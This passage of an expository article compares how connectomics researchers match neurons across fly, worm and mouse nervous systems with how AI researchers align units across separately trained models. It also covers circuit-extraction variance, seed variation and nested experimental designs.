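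In larger networks, the search can get stuck at a pairing that no small change improves, so researchers usually run it from many starting points and keep the best result. Vogelstein and colleagues shuffled the neurons of the *C. elegans* connectome 1,000 times, and FAQ restored the original order every time, while three competing methods never did. But this test matched the connectome to an exact copy of itself, and no two real nervous systems have identical wiring.

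### What helps on real connectomes

For a more realistic test, researchers can match the left side of a nervous system to the right, where they already know many of the true pairs. Early attempts used only the connections within each side. Pedigo, Winding and colleagues (2023), in *Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes*, added the connections that cross between sides. They minimised

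$$\lVert A_{LL} - PA_{RR}P^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lVert A_{LR}P^\top - PA_{RL} \rVert_F^2,$$

where $A_{LR}$ holds the connections from left to right, and so on. The second term expresses mirror symmetry. If a left neuron connects to the right-hand partner of some neuron $k$, its own right-hand partner should connect back across to $k$.

| Connectome | Neurons | Synapses that cross sides | Gain in accuracy |
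|---|---|---|---|
| *Pristionchus* roundworm, pharynx 1 | 18 | 30% | about 44% |
| *Pristionchus* roundworm, pharynx 2 | 22 | 32% | about 20% |
| *C. elegans*, hermaphrodite | 286 | 41% | about 29% |
| *C. elegans*, male | 360 | 37% | about 15% |
| Fly larva, part of the brain | 1,240 | 31% | about 22% |

The crossing connections helped in all five datasets, but simulations by Pedigo and colleagues showed that they can also reduce accuracy. In simulated networks with ten neurons per side, they varied how strongly the crossing connections in one direction correlated with those in the other. Including these connections reduced accuracy by about 29% when the correlation was zero, and helped only when it was above roughly 0.4. At low correlations, the algorithm often found a wrong pairing that gave fewer disagreements among the crossing connections than the true pairing did, as in the four-node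 example. The correlation was at least 0.70 in all five real connectomes, but researchers working on a new species will not know the correlation in advance.

Graph matching picks the pairing that makes two networks look most alike, so even unrelated networks will appear to agree to some extent. The number of connections that two matched networks share therefore means little unless it is compared with the number the same search finds for unrelated networks.

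Using several kinds of connection also improves accuracy. *C. elegans* neurons communicate through chemical synapses and direct electrical junctions, and researchers have mapped both. Pedigo and colleagues gave each kind its own matrix and looked for one pairing of neurons that suited both. In both sexes, this was more accurate than using either kind alone, and adding the crossing connections gave the best results. A second matrix can help because two neurons that look interchangeable in one may differ in the other.

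Known pairs, which researchers call seeds (unrelated to the random seeds of AI training), also help. If a left neuron receives strong input from one member of a seed pair, its partner on the right should receive strong input from the other member. Winding and colleagues started with 406 pairs from earlier studies of the fly larva and ran the matching from 50 random starting points. They ranked the candidate pairs by how often the runs agreed on them and reviewed each one by eye. Then they added the confirmed pairs to the seeds and repeated the process until no plausible candidates remained. The finding that 93% of larval brain neurons have a partner on the other side therefore depends on both the algorithm and human review. Most of the neurons left without partners were Kenyon cells.

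Pedigo and colleagues later ran their method 100 times on part of the larval brain, using all the published pairs as seeds. It matched some neurons that had no published partner to the same neuron in every run. In the six such pairs they illustrate, the two neurons have similar shapes. This is good evidence that those matches are correct, because the algorithm had no information about shape.

### Aligning a male and a female nerve cord

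In October 2024, FlyWire, the project behind the female brain map of that name, opened a competition to find out whether connections alone are enough to align two connectomes. The networks came from the nerve cords of a male and a female fly, with about 19,000 neurons each. Entrants received the synapse counts and nothing else: no cell types, no left and right labels and no known pairs. They had to submit a one-to-one pairing, which Lee, Matsliah and Saul (2026), in *AC⊕DC Search*, call an alignment, and the organisers scored it by

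$$J(\pi) = \sum_{i,k} \min\left(A_{ik},\, B_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}\right).$$

$J$ counts the synapses that the two networks share. Since $\min(a,b)$ is half of $a + b - |a-b|$, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the total absolute difference in synapse counts. The usual formula squares each difference, which gives a few very strong connections more influence.

Daniel Lee and Lawrence Saul won the competition, according to the Simons Foundation's *CCM Researchers Win Competition to Map Neural Connections in Fruit Fly Brain* (2025). Their method, ACDC, alternates between a continuous search, which works with fractional matches much like FAQ, and a discrete search, which swaps partners among definite pairings to raise the score. Swapping alone tends to get stuck, and the continuous search helps it escape. Lee and colleagues report that the program reaches a winning score in under ten minutes on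 a laptop. Interpretability researchers also use the name ACDC for an unrelated algorithm that extracts circuits from AI models.

In *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026) then used ACDC to assign cell types to about 13,000 neurons that lie entirely within a female's nerve cord. The reference was a male nerve cord with known types. They left out sensory neurons because their numbers differed too much between the two datasets. They also added two artificial nodes to mark left and right, which can't be told apart in a mirror-symmetric wiring diagram.

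A one-to-one pairing is as wrong for the nerve cord as it is for the brain. Even between two males, 1,174 of the 3,425 shared cell types (34%) have different numbers of neurons. The differences can be larger between the sexes. One type, vMS12, has 20 cells in the male and 7 in the female, so a one-to-one pairing has to give at least 13 of the male cells a partner of the wrong type or none at all. Matsliah and colleagues therefore used the pairing only as an intermediate step. For any male neuron $x$ and female neuron $y$, they calculated a similarity score:

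$$\text{Sim}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i\left[\min(A_{ix}, B_{\pi(i)y}) + \min(A_{xi}, B_{y\pi(i)})\right]}{\sum_i \omega_i\left[\max(A_{ix}, B_{\pi(i)y}) + \max(A_{xi}, B_{y\pi(i)})\right]}$$

The first term in each bracket compares the inputs of $x$ and $y$ from a matched pair of partners, and the second compares their outputs to that pair. If $x$ receives 10 units of input from partner $i$ and $y$ receives 6 from the partner's counterpart, 6 is added to the top sum and 10 to the bottom, both multiplied by $\omega_i$. The weight $\omega_i$ measures how well the connections of partner $i$ agree with those of its counterpart, so doubtful pairs count for less. Each female neuron then took the type of the male neuron most similar to it, even if ACDC had paired it with a different one, so several female neurons could share one male counterpart.

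### Telling a sex difference from a poor match

A low similarity score could mean that the sexes differ, or just that the neuron's connections vary a lot. To separate these possibilities, Matsliah and colleagues used the other side of the same animal as a yardstick. Their dimorphism score for a neuron is

$$\frac{\text{highest similarity to a neuron on the other side of the same cord}}{\text{highest similarity to a neuron in the other animal}}.$$

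A score near 1 means that the neuron resembles its counterpart in the other animal as closely as it resembles its own mirror image. Each cell type was classified by its median score. Types below 2 counted as the same in both sexes, types from 2 to 4 as dimorphic (present in both sexes but wired differently), and types above 4 as specific to one sex. The cutoffs are the nearest whole numbers that correctly sort the types whose sex differences were already known, and they have no theoretical basis.

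Among neurons lying entirely within the cord, this gave 144 dimorphic types, 205 male-specific types and 190 female-specific types. "Sex-specific" here means that no neuron in the other sex has similar enough connections. A neuron that comes from the same stem cell in both sexes can still count as sex-specific if its wiring has changed enough. Matsliah and colleagues say that confirming these types will require molecular and functional studies.

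As a baseline, Matsliah and colleagues aligned the male reference with the nerve cord of a second male, whose nervous system Berg and colleagues had mapped. Most neurons were about as similar to their counterparts in the other male as to those on the opposite side of their own cord, so the method doesn't find large differences between every pair of flies. But these two males had the same genotype, and the same group mapped both with the same techniques. The male reference map has about three times as many synapses as the female one. Matsliah and colleagues normalised the counts before aligning, but that cannot restore weak connections missing from one map. Some of the difference between the sexes may therefore come from how the maps were made. Comparing two females mapped by different groups would help show how much.

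Two expert reviews compared the connection-based matches with matches based on shape. The first covered 300 neurons for which the two methods disagreed.

| Verdict in 300 disputed cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Connection-based match better | 62% |
| Equally plausible | 26% |
| Shape-based match better | 7% |
| Both poor | 6% |

This review was a little unfair to shape-based matching, because it used only the top match, whereas experts normally look at the top three to five. A second reviewer assessed all 2,899 neurons that the two methods had typed differently, comparing the connection-based type with the best of the leading shape candidates. This reviewer preferred the connection-based type in 2,174 cases (about 75%) and the shape-based type in about 22%. Both reviewers were co-authors, and the first considered a neuron's partners as well as its shape, which probably favoured the connection-based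 match. Still, connections alone did well on these disputed neurons, which were the hard cases and made up less than a quarter of those that Matsliah and colleagues set out to classify.

With the cords aligned, Matsliah and colleagues could compare the male song circuit with its counterpart in females, which don't sing. Male flies sing by vibrating one wing. Two of the circuit's cell types, IN17A094 and IN03B024, have as many cells in the female as in the male and keep most of their branches and inputs, but they have almost no relative output in the female, so they look vestigial. Another type, dMS9, receives similar inputs in both sexes but sends its output to different neurons. In females, one of its targets is a female-only inhibitory type that connects to neurons controlling wing muscles used in song. Matsliah and colleagues suggest that this type may suppress song-like activity in females.

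Similar rerouting occurs in the abdomen. The descending neuron DNp13 makes females extend the egg-laying organ, which can be a way to reject a male. It preferentially targets motor neurons in females, but in males it targets neurons that probably release hormones. Finding the counterpart of a cell like DNp13 or dMS9 is therefore only a first step, because the counterpart can feed a different circuit. Researchers inferred most of these functions from wiring and will need experiments to confirm them.

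ACDC can currently handle about 20,000 to 25,000 neurons at once, because it stores the full connection matrices in memory. Aligning the wiring diagrams of two whole adult flies would mean matching one region at a time and keeping the matches consistent for neurons that regions share.

### Reordering the units of an AI model

Two AI models trained from different seeds pose a similar matching problem. A layer of a simple network computes $z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Its units can be reordered by setting

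$$W'_\ell = PW_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = Pb_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top.$$

The first two changes put the units in a new order, and the third adjusts the next layer to match, so the output stays the same for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculated that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each has about $10^{3498}$ such orderings. Two copies of one model could therefore look unrelated in a weight-by-weight comparison.

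Ainsworth and colleagues tried several ways to undo the reordering. In activation matching, they ran both models on the same data and found the permutation that minimised the squared difference between the activations in each layer. The squared difference for each pair of units doesn't depend on how the other units are paired, so this is an ordinary assignment problem, and each layer can be solved separately. But like pairing attention heads by what they do, this method assumes that corresponding units have similar functions.

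Weight matching uses no data at all, which makes it the closer relative of connectome matching. It looks for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights as close together as possible, which means maximising

$$\langle W_1^{A}, P_1W_1^{B}\rangle + \langle W_2^{A}, P_2W_2^{B}P_1^\top\rangle + \cdots + \langle W_L^{A}, W_L^{B}P_{L-1}^\top\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. The inputs and outputs of the two models have fixed identities, such as a particular pixel or a particular answer, so they act like the known pairs in connectomics. With only one hidden layer, they give every possible pair of units a fixed score, and the problem is easy. With two hidden layers, the weights between them have an unknown order on both sides, so each layer's best permutation depends on the other's.

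Ainsworth and colleagues proved that weight matching is NP-hard when there are more than two weight matrices. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best. In practice, they held all the layers but one fixed, solved an assignment problem for that layer, and cycled through the layers in random order until nothing improved. This took between seconds and a few minutes.

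### Averaging two models

Researchers can test an alignment between two models by averaging their weights. Suppose unit 5 responds to wheels in one model and to fur in the other. A unit with weights halfway between the two will probably respond properly to neither. If corresponding units have similar roles, the averaged model is much more likely to work.

The usual measure is the loss barrier. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the loss (the model's error), $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ as the two sets of weights and $\pi$ as the reordering, it is

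$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\Theta_B)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big).$$

A barrier near zero means that every mixture of the two models works about as well as the originals. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier on handwritten digits. They also reached one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using wide versions of ResNet, a common image architecture. On the larger ImageNet collection, alignment lowered the barrier by 67% but didn't remove it.

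Narrower models and models early in training kept a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering could connect, though ordinary training seems to avoid such pairs. A remaining barrier is hard to interpret because the search may have missed a better reordering.

### The extra symmetries of transformers

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways, besides reordering units, to rewrite a transformer without changing what it computes.

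- Attention heads in a layer can be reordered, because the model adds their outputs together.
- Within a head, the query and key weights affect attention only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse changes the individual numbers but leaves the product alone. The same is true of the value and output weights.
- The whole residual stream can be rotated, provided that every component that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. The usual normalisation step doesn't interfere, because it depends on the length of the vector and a rotation preserves length. An older version of the step also subtracts the mean, but it can be rewritten so that the same holds.

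The rotation is the biggest difference from connectomics. A reordering keeps each unit intact, but a rotation mixes all the coordinates of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one model to match any single coordinate in another. Because a neuron in a fly is a separate cell, researchers don't have to consider whether it corresponds to a blend of 500 neurons in another fly.

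Theus and colleagues accounted for these symmetries when aligning small transformers. Their weight matching compares heads by the two products, which don't depend on how the weights inside a head are written, and finds the rotation that brings the residual-stream weights closest together. Their "learned matching" starts from this alignment and adjusts it to lower the loss of the averaged model. They tested image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 categories), and a small version of the language model GPT-2 on books. The table gives the loss barriers.

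| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The zero barriers are less impressive than they look, because learned matching trains the alignment to pass this same test, although on different data. But Theus and colleagues found that training hardly changed the pairing of heads and MLP neurons that weight matching had produced. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. So for these models, the weights alone were enough to find a pairing that needed little revision. It is unclear whether this would hold for a large language model, since the GPT-2 models had only six layers and still had a barrier of 0.41.

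Mixture-of-experts models add another symmetry. They contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to a given input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that, under some technical conditions, the gate allows only two kinds of change that leave the model's outputs unchanged. One is reordering the experts along with their gate weights, and the other is adding the same amount to every expert's gate score. After aligning the experts, the researchers found low-loss paths between separately trained models in a range of designs.

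Designers can also give units fixed identities before training, so that nobody has to align them afterwards. They set some of each unit's weights to permanent values that are the same in every training run. Each unit can then implement some features with smaller trainable weights than other features would need, and training tends to favour small weights. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, worked out when this leads the same units to implement the same features in every run.

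They showed that making the units formally different isn't always enough to give each one a stable identity. Suppose a designer cuts a unit off from one pixel of an image. If neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, the unit can use those instead and implement the same features as any other unit. A difference can give a unit a stable identity only if it affects what the unit can do with the data it actually receives. When units do have stable identities, researchers can merge models without aligning them first. Such built-in differences are the nearest thing in AI to the fly's cell lineages, which constrain what a neuron can become before it has made any connections.

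### What a successful average shows about circuits

A low barrier is evidence that an alignment is good as a whole, but weaker evidence about any particular circuit. The loss is an average over many inputs, so a circuit for a rare task could be badly mismatched without changing the loss much. Wide models are also easier to average, and they may have enough spare units to tolerate some mismatched pairs.

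Two models can average well even if they have learned different things. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two models on different parts of CIFAR-100. One part had 20% of the examples from the first 50 categories and 80% from the rest, and the other had the reverse. After alignment, the merged model had a lower test loss than either original, although it was not more accurate. A more direct test of whether matched parts do the same job would be to extract a circuit from one model, use the alignment to find the corresponding heads and neurons in the other, and ablate them to see whether the same behaviour suffers.

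To check a matching between two flies' neurons, researchers use evidence that the matching algorithm didn't, since they can't average two flies as they can two models. They can hold back known pairs and count how many the algorithm recovers, or check whether the neurons it pairs have similar shapes and come from the same lineage. These checks reveal little about what a neuron does, but they do test whether the pairing is correct, because homologous neurons correspond whether or not an algorithm finds them. Separately trained models have no shared ancestry that would determine which parts correspond. If two alignments give equally good averages but pair the heads differently, researchers need further evidence about what those heads do to choose between them.

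## Individual variation and measurement error

Even when researchers have paired every neuron correctly, two maps will disagree about some connections. Measurement causes some of the disagreements, because people and software miss some synapses and record others that don't exist. Individuality causes others, since no two flies grow identical brains. The rest may reflect what the researcher wants to study, such as sex, age or species, or in AI models a change in size or training. For any one connection, the observed difference is the sum

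$$D = D_{\text{group}} + D_{\text{individual}} + D_{\text{measurement}}.$$

A researcher with one map from each group can measure only $D$. If two females typically differ as much as a male and a female do, the maps give no evidence of a sex difference. The comparison of male and female nerve cords therefore needed a second male.

A large sample of connections isn't enough to separate biological differences from measurement error. *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry* (Pedigo, Powell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two halves of the fly larva's brain, with 1,506 neurons on each side. About 1.6% of possible connections existed on the left and 1.7% on the right. Because each side has over two million possible connections, even this small gap gave a p-value below $10^{-23}$. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, at least if connections form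 independently. But the left side may have developed at a slightly different rate, or the researchers may have reconstructed it a little less completely, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Connection rates between groups of neurons differed significantly between the left and right sides for seven pairs of groups, and the right side had the higher rate in all seven. Adjusting for a uniform 7% gap between the sides removed all seven differences but produced two new ones, both in the outputs of Kenyon cells. Most of the apparent differences in specific pathways were probably due to the overall gap.

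### How much of a fly's wiring recurs

Schlegel and colleagues also compared connections across the three hemispheres in the FlyWire and hemibrain maps. They treated each cell type as one node, so an edge represents all the synapses from neurons of one type onto neurons of another.

Schlegel and colleagues found 572,980 edges in at least one hemisphere. Only 53% of the hemibrain's edges also appeared in FlyWire. Overlap between the two sides of the FlyWire brain was slightly higher, with 61% of the left side's edges appearing on the right and 59% of the right side's appearing on the left. The 53% figure therefore doesn't by itself show a large difference between individuals. When the researchers expressed each edge as a share of its target's input, which corrects for unequal completeness, edges of a given strength recurred almost equally often within and between brains.

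The edges that don't recur are mostly weak. An edge with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in one FlyWire hemisphere and a 16% chance of appearing in both. Edges with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time, and they made up 16% of all edges but held about 79% of the synapses. Two flies can therefore differ in almost half of their edges even though most of their synapses belong to edges they share.

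Strong edges occasionally fail to recur too. The descending neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from the cell type PLP146 on the right side of the FlyWire brain, but none on the left or in the hemibrain. An edge that does recur may have a very different strength. Edges with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and one in twenty had only one or two. Of the edges with 30 synapses on one side of FlyWire, a quarter had 21 or fewer on the other side.

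### Simulating the measurement error

Schlegel and colleagues simulated measurement error to find out how much of this variation in strength it could explain. They first built a hypothetical true connectome by scaling up each observed synapse count to allow for synapses not attached to a proofread neuron. They then kept a random subset of the synapses, matching the completeness of each brain region, and added and deleted synapses at the detection software's known error rates. Repeating this many times gave the range of counts that measurement error alone could produce for each edge.

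Suppose an edge truly has 40 synapses on each side of the brain, and the map captures each synapse with probability 0.75. The map will show an average of 30 synapses on each side, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40 \times 0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 2.7$. The two counts will differ by seven or more about one time in ten, before counting any false detections.

In the real data, 65% of left–right pairs fell within the middle 90% of the simulated range, and for weak edges the share approached 100%. For example, an edge with 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right fell within that range. Schlegel and colleagues therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a difference of 30% or less in an edge's strength may be entirely due to technical noise, so researchers should be cautious about interpreting it.

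The 65% is the share of pairs whose difference fell inside the range expected from measurement error, not the share of variation that measurement error causes. A difference inside the range could still be biological, but the data can't show that it is. If measurement error were the only cause, about 90% of pairs should have fallen inside, so the shortfall is evidence of real variation. However, the simulation removes synapses at random, whereas one tracing error can detach a whole branch with dozens of them, so the true range of technical error may be wider.

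### A fly with a third more Kenyon cells

Some individual differences are too big for measurement error to explain. Each side of the FlyWire brain has about 35% more Kenyon cells than the hemibrain. Pedigo and colleagues note that researchers often use left-right differences as a proxy for differences between individuals. Here that proxy would have greatly underestimated the difference, since the two sides of the FlyWire brain differ by only 17 Kenyon cells.

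Most of the extra cells belong to one type, KCg-m, which is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire. Starving larvae of protein can increase the number of these cells, so the two flies may have had different diets.

The wiring seems to compensate. Each KCg-m cell in FlyWire receives input from between five and six kinds of odour-carrying neuron on average, compared with almost nine in the hemibrain, though each connection is about as strong. It also receives proportionally less inhibition, so the balance between excitation and inhibition stays similar. In both brains, KCg-m cells as a population receive 45% of all synapses onto Kenyon cells. The large difference between single cells in these flies therefore nearly disappears when whole populations are compared.

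### Worms and mice

Genetic differences can't fully explain individual variation. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. The number of synapses grew from about 1,300 to about 8,000, so they had to separate differences due to age from differences between individuals. They called a connection stable if it kept its relative strength at every age, developmentally dynamic if it changed consistently with age, and variable if it followed no trend and was missing from some animals.

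| Connections in adult worms | Share of connections |
|---|---|
| Stable | about 43% |
| Developmentally dynamic | about 14% |
| Variable | about 43% |

As in the fly, the variable connections were weak. They averaged 1.4 synapses each, compared with 6.6 for stable ones, and contained only 16% of all synapses. Some may be misclassified, because six of the eight worms were larvae, each of a different age, so a brief developmental change would look like individual variation.

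Randel, Shahidi and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome*, mapped the eye circuit in two larvae of the marine worm *Platynereis*, both three days old and from the same batch. With the neurons grouped by type, connection strengths had a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two larvae. Randel and colleagues say the differences could be developmental or technical, and at least one was technical. The first map left out most of the trunk and showed no targets for five cells that they had taken for motor neurons. The second map covered the whole body and showed that these cells were more likely interneurons.

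In the first larva, one motor neuron on the right side connected to motor neurons on the left, and no other motor neuron crossed over. The second larva had the same connections on the same side, which makes it less likely that the asymmetry was an accident in a single animal.

Mouse muscle is at the other extreme. In *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome*, Lu, Tapia and colleagues (2009) traced every motor axon in six copies of a small muscle at the base of the ear. Each copy had about 15 axons and 200 muscle fibres. They compared the branching of left and right axons by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Pairs from the same animal needed 9.00 edits on average, about the same as the 8.87 needed for randomly simulated trees.

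This result depends on how the researchers paired the axons, because they matched them by the number of muscle fibres each one controlled, or by rank on that measure. If the largest axon on the left isn't the true counterpart of the largest on the right, the comparison would find no resemblance even if true counterparts were alike. The comparison also covered only the shape of the branches, not which fibres they reached. Lu and colleagues suggest that the variation arises because axons compete for muscle fibres after birth, so small early differences can lead to quite different outcomes.

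### Extracting a circuit from the same model twice

An AI model's weights are known exactly, but an extracted circuit is still an estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much that estimate varies. The usual procedure is activation patching, applied to one edge at a time. With a prompt $x$ and an altered version $x'$, each edge $e$ gets the score

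$$S_e(x, x') = M(x \text{ with } e \text{ set to its value on } x') - M(x),$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges that matter most. Exact scores require separate runs of the model for every edge on every prompt, so most researchers estimate them from gradients instead.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for edges in GPT-2 small. The typical edge's score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean, so an edge that matters a lot on one prompt may matter much less on another. When they used the fastest gradient approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

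They then repeatedly extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. "Circuit error" in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed between extractions | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
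|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd because new prompts should normally change a result at least as much as resampling the old ones. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism survives changes in wording better than individual edges survive sampling noise. But the paraphrasing average leaves out the agreement task, so the rows aren't quite comparable. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

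Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On the year task, circuits were extracted from the instruction-trained Llama with seven combinations of settings. One circuit with 28 edges and another with 10 shared only three. Each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so circuit error gives no reason to prefer either one. The difference in size limits their overlap, but it can't explain why seven of the smaller circuit's ten edges are missing from the larger one.

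The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker because every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. We can't infer much about how stable a good circuit would be from the instability of circuits that reproduce the behaviour so badly.

### Why the extracted circuits vary

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of this variation to the gradient approximation. A popular method, EAP-IG, moves the input from $x'$ to $x$ in $K$ small steps. At each step it records the gradient $g_k$, which is how sensitive the output is to an activation $a$. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that happens during that step:

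$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the gradient is 5 but the activation doesn't change. In the second, the activation rises by 1 but the gradient is 0. This activation contributed nothing to the output, and CEAP scores it 0, whereas EAP-IG scores it 2.5.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models and three tasks, using four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. So some of the variation is measurement error that a better method can remove.

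Circuits for differently worded prompts also varied because GPT-2 small apparently uses different edges for sentences that a person would treat as the same task. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts they had built from several sentence templates. On the agreement task, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Training models with mostly zero weights didn't clearly fix this. A circuit averaged over all the templates would then mix different circuits, which may be why paraphrasing seemed to have fairly little effect when Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts.

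Some of the alarming numbers come from the yardstick. Researchers often judge a circuit by its unfaithfulness,

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is how far the preference for the right answer shifts between $x'$ and $x$. If the full model shifts by 0.80 and the circuit by 0.70, $U$ is 0.125. If the model shifts by 0.01 and the circuit by 0.11, the gap is the same size but $U$ is 10. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually came from prompts on which the full model itself barely responded. They consider this variation largely benign.

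### When another seed learns another circuit

Retraining a model from a new seed shows how much individual models differ. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on sequences of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and the head in the second layer learned to attend almost entirely to that bracket. In four harder versions of the task, blocking this attention link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point.

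One seed reached similar accuracy to the others, but its specialised head was in the first layer. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they trained four seeds on subject–verb agreement. In three of them, blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried some of the information through the first layer, so they had to block the link in both layers. A researcher who had trained only one seed could easily have mistaken the layer for part of the solution.

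Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained six copies of a model with 51 million parameters and 128 attention heads, each from a different random seed, to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Xu looked for heads whose output began to vary with the code word during training. These were four heads in the first layer in one seed, but in the other five they were in the last three layers, and their positions usually differed between seeds.

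Xu then swapped the lists for two of the seeds, removing from each model the heads identified in the other.

| Heads removed | Accuracy of seed A | Accuracy of seed B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 53% |
| Seed A's four first-layer heads | 15% | 25% |
| Seed B's four late-layer heads | 84% | 27% |

Seed A works without the late-layer heads, so the two models do differ. But removing the first-layer heads damaged seed B as well, even though the search hadn't picked them there. Xu concludes that both models use the first-layer heads and that seed B also uses others. If so, the two lists made the models look more different than they are, because the search missed part of seed B's circuit.

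Xu checked that removing other first-layer heads did no harm in seed A, but the results for seed B include no such check, so removing any four first-layer heads might have hurt that model. Xu also tested seed B after 2,000 training steps and seed A after 4,000, so training time may account for some of the difference between them, as age can in worms.

### Separating the sources with a nested design

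Researchers can estimate each source of variation by repeating the study at every level. Suppose a lab wants to know whether adding computer code to the training data moves a circuit towards the early layers. It measures the share of the circuit's total score in the first half of the layers, so it doesn't need to pair heads between models. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Train $n_s$ models from different seeds with each training recipe.
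2. Draw $n_p$ fresh sets of prompts for each model.
3. Extract the circuit $n_r$ times from each set, with new random noise in the altered prompts each time.

The variance of the average result for one recipe is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{n_s n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{extraction}}}{n_s n_p n_r}.$$

More prompts and extractions reduce only the last two terms. Suppose the standard deviations are 6 percentage points between seeds, 4 between sets of prompts and 3 between extractions, and the two recipes differ by 8 points. Both designs below use 100 extractions per recipe.

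| Design for each recipe | Variance of the average | Standard error of the difference | 8 points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seed, 20 prompt sets, 5 extractions | 36 + 0.8 + 0.09 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 seeds, 5 prompt sets, 2 extractions | 3.6 + 0.32 + 0.09 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With one seed per recipe, the lab can't estimate the seed variance. It would probably calculate a standard error of 1.3 from the variation it can measure, and report a difference of six standard errors when the true figure is less than one. With ten seeds, it can estimate the variance one level at a time. Repeated extractions from one prompt set give the extraction variance. Subtracting extraction's contribution from the variance between prompt sets gives the prompt variance, and the same subtraction one level higher gives the seed variance. The lab needs to check settings such as the approximation method separately,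 by repeating the whole analysis with each reasonable choice.

Connectomics studies rarely include enough animals to estimate individual variation. The three hemispheres that Schlegel and colleagues compared came from two flies, so their sample size for differences between individuals is two. For small AI models, it is practical to train with ten or more random seeds. Sharma and colleagues needed six to eight hours for each of their harder bracket models, which have fewer than 140,000 parameters.

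Xu considers this kind of study too expensive for models with a billion parameters or more. A rough calculation suggests that the limit depends on the group's budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters and 300 billion tokens needs about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. On a chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, this takes about 1,250 hours, or 12,500 for ten seeds. That is a lot for a small academic group but not for a large company. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 3,500 times as much computation, or about 44 million chip-hours for ten seeds.

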